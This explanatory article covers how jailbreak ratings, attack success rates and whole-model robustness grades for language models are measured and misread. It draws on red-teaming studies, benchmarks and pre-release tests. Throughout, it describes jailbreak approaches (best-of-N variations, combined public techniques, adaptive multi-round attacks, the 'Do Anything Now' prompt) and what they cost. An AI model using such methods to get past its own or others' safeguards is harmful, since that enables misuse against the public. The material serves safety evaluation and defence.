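# Deciding whether to deploy a language model with a medium jailbreak rating

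## What a medium rating can refer to

A large language model is an AI system that produces text and computer code in response to written requests. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for working malware or help with a biological weapon, and add further protections around the model. Before release, testers attack those protections with the developer's permission, in a practice called red-teaming. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what its protections are meant to block.

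A "low" jailbreak rating would rarely delay a model's release and a "critical" one would be hard to ignore, but a "medium" rating doesn't settle whether to release the model. It is also ambiguous, because raters use such labels for a single jailbreak technique, for a whole model's resistance to jailbreaks, and for the harm the model could enable. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

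### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines four kinds. Access controls limit who can use a model. Safety training teaches the model to refuse. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and outputs during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a similar arrangement of refusals, classifiers and later detection. The safeguards are layered so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others.

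The layers can fail separately, and testers can detect this only by switching some of them off. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra this way in the weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those would have missed a serious problem in the early variant. A rating applies only to the configuration of model and safeguards that was tested, and readers need to know which one that was.

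Definitions of a jailbreak differ on borderline cases. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, covers only what a user types in. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, also covers changes to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. The wider definition matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that makes safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Some failures hardly matter; for example, Anthropic doesn't try to stop techniques that get Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), because it publishes those instructions itself.

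### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an early example of a universal jailbreak, a block of text nicknamed "Do Anything Now". Users of the first ChatGPT could add it to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

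Testers need a cutoff for counting a jailbreak as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A technique that worked on 70% of requests would not count, although an attacker would have little reason to care about the difference. A finding of "no universal jailbreaks" therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model.

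Some jailbreaks do not reach anything harmful. Developers often set a classifier to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company statement of 30 June, uses this margin to sort jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin to a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one gives access to an entire class of dangerous behaviours. When the margin is wide, ordinary users see the model refuse reasonable requests.

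Anthropic regards narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of "low to moderate severity", because narrowness limits what an attacker can do. This is probably right for an attack that needs many different steps, since a technique that helps with one step leaves the attacker to manage the rest. It is less convincing when one answer is enough for the attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* treats limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains as dangerous, and Anthropic's own draft on severity allows that a narrow technique might find a new critical flaw in software that half the world runs. Broader jailbreaks are usually more dangerous, but there are exceptions, so anyone reading a "medium" rating should check both how broad the jailbreak is and how much harm it could do.

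### Why developers do not expect to remove jailbreaks

In its 30 June statement, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It expected testers to find many minor ones in its models and some narrow harmful ones. Anthropic had a motive for saying so, because it was emerging from a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model, and a single jailbreak counts less against a developer if jailbreaks seem unavoidable.

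However, people with no such stake reach much the same view. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no finite set of examples can teach it to judge every possible wording correctly. More and better examples reduce its mistakes, but leave some for an attacker to find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, one of its researchers reports that all the models remain vulnerable. The researcher adds that some safeguards are improving because of effort and investment rather than more capable models.

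Developers can change how much work a jailbreak takes. The same researcher describes one model on which testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for a narrow category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. CNAS cites an Anthropic defence that, by January 2026, had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, although narrow ones still worked. Three months later, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

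FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, and each attack combined publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

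For this reason, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, with monitoring to catch the ones that succeed. Developers also cannot make "no known jailbreaks" a condition for release, because no current model would meet it. The useful questions are about degree, and a medium rating is an answer to one of them.

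### One technique, a whole model, or a risk

First, the testers may have rated a single technique. Such a rating reflects the jailbreak's uplift, meaning how much it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow, and how easily the attacker could obtain and use the jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft scale of this kind in July 2026, with "medium" in the middle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own draft in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's scale as running from low to critical. Both drafts deal with cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on its version while it collects comments.

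"Medium" can also describe how well a whole model resists many jailbreaks. Evaluators do not agree on a unit for this grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses grades such as "Very Good", which compare a system with a reference system. FAR.AI reports how much money it takes to break a model. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, publishes attack success rates, which are the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the model gave the harmful output. Because a "medium" for a whole model may summarize a percentage or a sum of money, it helps to ask for the underlying figure.

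Finally, a medium rating can refer to a risk level, which concerns the harm that the model could enable. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses the capability thresholds that developers use for this purpose, which require them to add safeguards once a model can contribute to sufficiently serious harm. A risk level can describe the model before safeguards or the residual risk that remains after they are added. A medium level before safeguards means that even someone who jailbreaks the model completely could do only limited harm with it, while a medium residual risk may describe a very dangerous model with good but imperfect safeguards.

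| What the raters assessed | Question behind the rating | What can change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| One technique | What does this jailbreak give an attacker, and how easily? | A fix that blocks it, or other tools that catch up with what it unlocks |
| A whole model | How often, or at what cost, do many different attacks succeed? | New safeguards or new methods of attack |
| A risk level | How serious is the harm that the model could enable? | A change in the model's abilities or, for residual risk, in its safeguards |

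GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the ratings can disagree. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking its safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological ones. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, listed one day later, are 5.7% and 6.2%, so Astra is comparatively resistant on this measure. Its risk level is nevertheless high. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the release, which places Astra at the company's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and at Critical for cybersecurity. If a tester then reported a new technique that unlocks a single harmful task, and reviewers rated it medium, the model would have a good grade, a medium technique and a high risk level. All three can be correct because the success rate is an average over many attacks, most of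 which fail, while the technique rating concerns one that works and the risk level concerns what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a real case of this kind. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but AI Frontiers reports that researchers have found one and used it to get the model's help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true because a clean result covers only the attacks the testers ran, and FAR.AI tried only combinations of public techniques.

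A model's resistance to jailbreaks and the danger it poses can also increase together. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still tightened GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, according to the model's safety overview.

### Who rates, and what can follow

Four kinds of rater produce these results, and they have different levels of access. The developer has the most, including access to versions without safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms and to compare each model with the one before it. Those comparisons show whether a model has improved, but not how it compares with competitors' models.

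Outside evaluators such as Gray Swan, FAR.AI and SecureBio can run the same tests on several companies' models, but their time and access are limited. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

Government institutes are the third kind. UK AISI has tested advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the US Department of Commerce.

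The buyer often knows the least about the model. A bank or hospital that builds a service on someone else's model usually has to rely on published results, although its own use may differ from anything the testers tried. A buyer who hosts an open-weight model takes on more of the work, since no developer stands between the model and its users. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter says that whoever hosts such a model needs to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

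The decision has four possible outcomes, whoever does the rating. One is that the developer simply releases the model, which sometimes happens even when its resistance to jailbreaks is weak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both on the market when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in them.

A developer can release the model with conditions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company set stricter default limits on cybersecurity help because of what the models could do, and that it adjusted their refusals after early tests showed they were less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits get in the way of some legitimate security research.

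The third outcome is limited access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, but released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the general public. A developer can therefore make two decisions about one underlying model at the same time. A decision can also change over time. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

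The fourth is delay. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September 2026 release because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

None of the four is final. CNAS lists responses to a new jailbreak discovered after release, ranging from patching the one technique, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. A company can still use all of these for models it hosts itself, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

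## How attack success rates are measured and what they miss

Many ratings of a model's resistance to jailbreaks start from an attack success rate (ASR). A tester draws up a list of harmful goals, such as obtaining working ransomware, and attacks the model in pursuit of each one. A judge then decides which outputs are harmful. The judge is usually another language model, because a large test produces more text than people can read. The ASR is a simple fraction:

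ASR = successes ÷ opportunities

Testers define the numerator and denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) differently, so two careful tests of the same model can give very different percentages. An ASR of 5% could mean that the model is hard to break or that the tester stopped early.

### Attempts, goals and budgets

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful goals ten times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts produce harmful outputs. Those outputs cover 20 of the goals, and for five of those goals the model produced a harmful output on the first try. The tester could report a success rate of 4% of attempts, 20% of goals within ten tries, or 5% of goals on the first try.

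| What the tester counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs among all attempts | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Goals reached at the first try | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Goals reached within ten tries | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

The per-attempt rate tells a developer what one try is worth to an attacker. The rate within a budget of tries is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, and it can only rise as the tester allows more tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it as follows, where K is the largest number of tries per goal:

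ASR within K tries = goals with at least one success in K tries ÷ all goals

Researchers often leave the denominator of an attack success rate (ASR) unclear. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) and found that definitions of ASR are often ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation. They also consider the name misleading, because ASR normally counts goals rather than attacks.

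### What repeated tries do to a small rate

A low rate per attempt can become a high one for a patient attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and one who makes 400 tries has about a 98% chance. A developer can lower these figures without making the model itself more resistant. For example, suspending accounts that keep making harmful requests reduces K, the number of tries.

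The same arithmetic limits what a test with no successful attacks can show. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would still produce 300 straight failures about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This is an example of the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3 ÷ n after n attempts without a success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

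Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model. With one try per request, none of their three automated judges counted any successes. With 100 tries per request, all three judges counted a success on at least 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. By the rule of three, no successes in 50 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, so the single-try result was not strong evidence that the model was safe.

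Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. But some goals are much easier to reach than others, and an average doesn't show this. For example, attacks on one model might always succeed for one goal out of 100 and never for the rest, while attacks on another succeed 1% of the time for every goal. Both models have an ASR of 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has reached 1% of the goals on the first model and about 63% on the second.

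Gray Swan's published attack success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons is 1.4% per attempt. If every goal were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76%. If most of the successes come from a few easy goals, the real figure is much lower. The 1.4% alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested five open-weight models with "best-of-N" attacks, in which the attacker makes many random variations of one request and needs only one of them to work. On two of the models, Biroli made 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful requests. Earlier researchers had reported that success follows a power law, which would mean that every doubling of the number of tries cuts the share of goals not yet reached by the same proportion. Biroli found instead that the exponent, which determines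 the size of the cut, rose with the number of tries. It was 0.1 at two tries, where a doubling removes about 7% of the remaining goals, and above 2 at several hundred, where a doubling removes more than three quarters of them.

Biroli attributes this to differences in difficulty between goals. A model based on this idea, fitted to the first 100 variations, predicted the share of goals still unreached at up to 10,000 variations to within about 25%. A power law fitted to the same data was wrong by a factor of up to 20, depending on the judge. A developer who stops at 100 variations therefore shouldn't extend the curve by eye to estimate what a determined attacker could do. However, the study covers only small models and random variations, not attackers who read each refusal and adapt to it.

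Difficulty also affects the rule of three. If the 300 failed attempts were ten tries at each of 30 goals, the tester has tested only 30 goals. Even if those 30 are completely safe, up to about 10% of the goals an attacker might choose could still be vulnerable.

### Who decides that an output is harmful

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model or attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model, and compared three automated judges. The simplest counts an attack as successful if the output contains no phrases from a list of refusals. The others are a classifier trained on human preferences and a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

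For attacks that use less widely spoken languages, the ASR was 96.0% when measured by the phrase check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the outputs from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These outputs contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker.

No judge was always the strictest, so a reader cannot correct for this with a standard adjustment. On a different attack, the classifier found no successes at all, while the language model's judgments gave an ASR of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against independent human labels, so the disagreement alone does not show which judge was right.

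Counting partial or useless answers as successes is a common cause of inflated rates. A jailbroken model may give confident instructions that omit quantities or name the wrong materials. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a judge that splits each harmful question into up to five smaller ones, scores the answer to each, and adds up the weighted scores. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 98.5% of 400 examples when the only options were success and failure, and on 86.3% when "partial success" was also an option.

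Chu and colleagues then rescored five known attacks on four models. One attack's ASR on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from a reported figure above 93% to 69% under the new judge. For every attack, complete answers made up at most a quarter of the counted successes. This is a good reason to report partial and complete answers separately. Partial answers still matter, because an attacker who already knows most of a procedure may need only the missing part. The tested models are also old, and a more capable model may give fuller answers once its safeguards fail.

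Judges make mistakes in both directions, and the effect on the ASR follows a simple formula:

measured ASR = (share of harmful outputs the judge catches × true ASR) + (share of harmless outputs the judge wrongly flags × (1 − true ASR))

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a difference between two models that are equally vulnerable. In their example, both models have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of the outputs from each. On one model, it catches 90% of the harmful outputs but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

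False alarms matter most when the true rate is low, as it usually is for the best-protected models. Suppose a model's true ASR is 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. The measured ASR is then about 1.4%, and roughly two thirds of the counted successes are false. Repeated tries make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each goal got 50 tries and the errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would give a perfectly safe model an ASR of about 39.5%.

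People should check a sample of an automated judge's decisions by hand. Biroli arranged a blind human review of 500 outputs and found that 14% of those flagged by one automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% for another. The reviewers also found harm in 3% of the outputs that both judges had passed.

A model can have a high ASR without doing anything dangerous if the requests used to test it are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it.

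### Why rates from different tests are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if both estimate the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. That quantity depends on the threat model, which specifies what counts as success, what goals the attacker might have, and what the attacker can do. They liken the usual mistake, comparing rates from different threat models, to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Running more attempts does not make such rates comparable.

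Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. Their attack had 392 tries at each goal, while the rival's ASR counted only one output per goal. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of reaching the goal at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each plain harmful request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a high randomness setting, and reached 83% of the goals. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on the same model with about the same number of tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repeated attempts.

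Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse when the number of tries allowed changes. In their original test of one model, an attack with up to 25 tries per goal had a 64% success rate, and another with a single try had a 32% success rate. When both were allowed up to five tries, the first dropped to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

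Testers also choose an attack's settings, and they often publish only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two kinds of attack on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. They ran one attack in nine configurations and the other in 36. They compared the success rate of the best single configuration with "union coverage", the share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeded.

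| Attack and model | Best single configuration | All configurations together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine configurations, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| Nine configurations, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| 36 configurations, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| 36 configurations, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| 36 configurations, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

The best configuration missed between 18 and 33 percentage points of the coverage an attacker would get by trying every configuration. Its attack success rate also overstates what an attacker would get from a randomly chosen configuration. Across the 36 configurations on Mistral-7B, the average rate was about 16%, compared with 81% for the best.

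Some of the extra coverage may come from having more tries, since 36 configurations give the attacker 36 chances at each request. Maple and colleagues did not run the best configuration 36 times for comparison. Their result still matters to a defender, because a real attacker can change settings as easily as repeat them. A developer who fixes only the requests that the best configuration unlocked would miss those that only other configurations unlocked.

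None of this weakens the evidence from a single working jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to comparisons between rates and accept that red-teaming is often useful for proving that a failure exists. If a tester shows that a model will give usable help with a serious attack, the developer has to deal with that failure whatever the attack success rate.

### A worked case: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

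Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, applied the same kind of measurement to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. The success rate was calculated per attempt, so the same goal could count several times.

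In the first version of the study, the strongest attack had an ASR of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. Each attempt was a whole search, in which an attacking model rewrote its request over several rounds in response to the target's replies. These figures are therefore closer to the success rate within a limited number of rounds than to the chance that one message succeeds. Most successes came in the first one or two rounds, so the formula for independent tries would not describe this attack well.

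Attacks that used fixed disguises made up about 70% of all attempts but almost never worked, with an ASR of 0.18% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Pooling every attempt on Opus 4.8 gives 1,620 confirmed jailbreaks, an ASR of only 2.4%. A developer could therefore truthfully publish either 2.4% or 11.5% for the same model from the same test. A third measure, the share of goals that at least one attack reached, lies somewhere between 11.5% and 20.7%. The range can't be narrowed because the published counts don't show how much the successes of different attacks overlapped.

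The study also shows the effect of changing the judges. At first, Franco required a majority of three language models to confirm each jailbreak. The most lenient of the three confirmed 99–100% of the candidates, and Franco concluded that it had in effect decided the vote by itself. In a revision, Franco used five judges and required at least four to agree. The number of confirmed jailbreaks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5.

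That revision added Fable 5.1, a newer version of Fable 5. On the attacks that Franco ran on all three models, the ASR was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded about three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. However, Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, and a better attacker could account for some of the increase. The result is a good reason to retest after an update, but it does not show how much less resistant Fable 5.1 is.

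An overall rate also combines goals of very different importance. Franco's list includes malware and child exploitation, but about a fifth of it covers topics such as medical, legal and financial advice. According to the first panel of judges, the strongest attack on Fable 5 succeeded on 0.4% of the cybersecurity goals and 13.7% of the child safety goals. On Opus 4.8, the figures were 11.4% and 27.6%. A company worried mainly about cyberattacks would see a large difference between the two models, while one that runs a service for teenagers would have reason to worry about both.

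The ASR applies only to attacks, so multiplying it by the total number of conversations does not give a valid estimate of harm. Franco argues that at millions of interactions a day, even these rates mean a steady stream of harmful outputs, but that depends on how many of those interactions are attacks. The test also left out system prompts, output filters and monitoring, which Franco expects would reduce attack success in practice.

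Franco's 620 successes against Fable 5 do not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for it, because Franco counted every individual success.

### What to report beside the rate

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs the raw counts behind the percentage, including the number of goals, the number of tries at each one, and the number of goals reached. They also need a confidence interval, or at least the rule-of-three bound when there were no successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing how the share of goals reached rises with the number of tries. They also recommend testing plain requests with the same number of tries, to show how much the jailbreak adds to simple repetition. If testers keep the result for every goal, the developer can see whether the successes come from a few weak points or are spread widely across the goals.

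The report should also describe the attacker. Maple and colleagues ask testers to list every configuration they ran and to give the best result, the average and the union coverage. The report should include the time, money and computing power the attack needed, because two attacks with the same number of tries can need very different amounts of each. It should also describe the target's configuration, including which safeguards were active.

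Readers also need to know which judge was used and what it counted as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, because an overall accuracy figure can hide differences in error rates that distort a comparison. If a model has only a few dozen successes, relevant experts could read all of them and assess how many would really help an attacker, which the success rate doesn't measure.

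Finally, testers should break down the results by type of harm. Suppose that they reached 6 of 200 cyberattack goals within 100 tries each, with all production safeguards on, and that human experts found two of the six answers complete enough to use. A release team can judge how serious those two answers are and try to block them, which it cannot do if it knows only that the ASR was 3%. If a developer defines "medium" as a range of success rates without also fixing the goals, the number of tries and the judge, a model could move from medium to low just because the tester changed one of them.

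## How a whole model is graded for resistance to jailbreaks

Evaluators who grade a whole model can measure different things, even when they use the same requests, attacks and judge. MLCommons measures how many fewer safe answers a model gives under attack. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and UK AISI records how long an expert takes to find one. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite order, and some have no middle grade.

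### Safe answers lost under attack

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark as a draft in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how it works. Testers send a model 1,200 harmful requests in twelve categories, which range from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. A judge model labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Software then rewrites every request with every attack tactic in the set, and the same judge labels the new answers. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

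Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Across 39 open-weight models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9% on plain requests to 60.1% under jailbreak attack, a drop of about 20 percentage points. According to MLCommons, all 39 scored worse under attack. A trial of five models that also accept images found a drop of about 25 points, although one of the five did slightly better under attack.

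The gap alone can mislead, because a model that already gives many unsafe answers has fewer safe ones to lose. Sexual content had the smallest average gap of the twelve categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe answers under attack, at 52.9%. Hate speech had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, but 63.2% of the answers under attack were still safe. Goel and colleagues suggest that organizations set a maximum gap for each category before release. Such a limit makes sense only alongside a minimum share of safe answers.

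MLCommons also gives each model one of five grades based on its results. For all but the top grade, it divides the model's share of unsafe answers by that of a reference model, a fairly small open-weight system that performs well in ordinary use.

| Grade | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference model's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference model's share |
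| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference model's share |
| Poor | 3 times the reference model's share or more |

Suppose the reference model gives unsafe answers to 20% of plain requests. Another model does so for 18%, which is 0.9 times the reference rate, so its ordinary safety grade is Good. If attacks raise its unsafe rate to 38%, that is 1.9 times the same 20%, so its jailbreak grade is Fair.

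In the real test, 35 of the 39 models had a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades, and no model did better than Good. The other four models kept their grade even though their scores fell, which is possible because each grade covers a wide range of scores. In the example above, Good covers 10% to 30% unsafe answers.

The judge was not accurate enough for fine distinctions. In a check that used the benchmark's attacks, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers, so a model in the example that gave only safe answers would score very close to the border between Good and Fair. Goel and colleagues accept that this accuracy is too low for a full release, but consider the judge consistent enough for rough grades.

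The choice of attacks also affects the grade. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, although some are far more effective than others. All but one tactic cut at least one model's share of safe answers by more than 30 points, while the weakest had almost no effect overall. Adding weak tactics would therefore improve the grades without making any model safer, and a real attacker would use the strongest tactic. This is one reason to heed the warning from Goel and colleagues that the grades do not measure risk.

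Version 0.7, from February 2026, is an attempt to choose attacks more systematically. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object that many tests include one attack and leave out another without a stated reason, so well-known jailbreaks crowd out less familiar kinds. They sort attacks by how each one manipulates the model, with every attack in exactly one category, so that testers can draw a balanced sample.

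MLCommons states that version 0.7 is "not a Benchmark release", and it included no new grades. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed the version 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.7 also leaves out attacks that take place over several messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that single-message benchmarks, including AILuminate, understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells AI security products, but its argument is consistent with the fact that repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success.

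Buyers cannot use the version 0.5 results to choose a model because MLCommons withheld the models' names. The results do show that an ordinary safety grade is a poor predictor of how a model will behave under attack.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) names the models it tests and covers only the most dangerous uses. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

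Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight harmful requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in that domain. FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least three quarters of the requests, or 54.

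| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. The dollar figures assume random search, so an experienced attacker could probably spend much less on queries. They also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, which most attackers would have to build for themselves. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

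None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, this means with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for either model. FAR.AI derives its $14,200 figure from the same rule. However, 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so there could still be nearly that many working jailbreaks that a random search would rarely find.

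The bound also applies only to random draws from this set. The expert's 500 attacks were not a random sample, and nobody knows how many techniques exist outside the 67. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, mainly because they cost more to run, although Timm and colleagues note that these can be especially effective against the best-protected models. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker showed chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, which suggests that leaving out adaptive attacks matters. The grade also doesn't count narrow jailbreaks.

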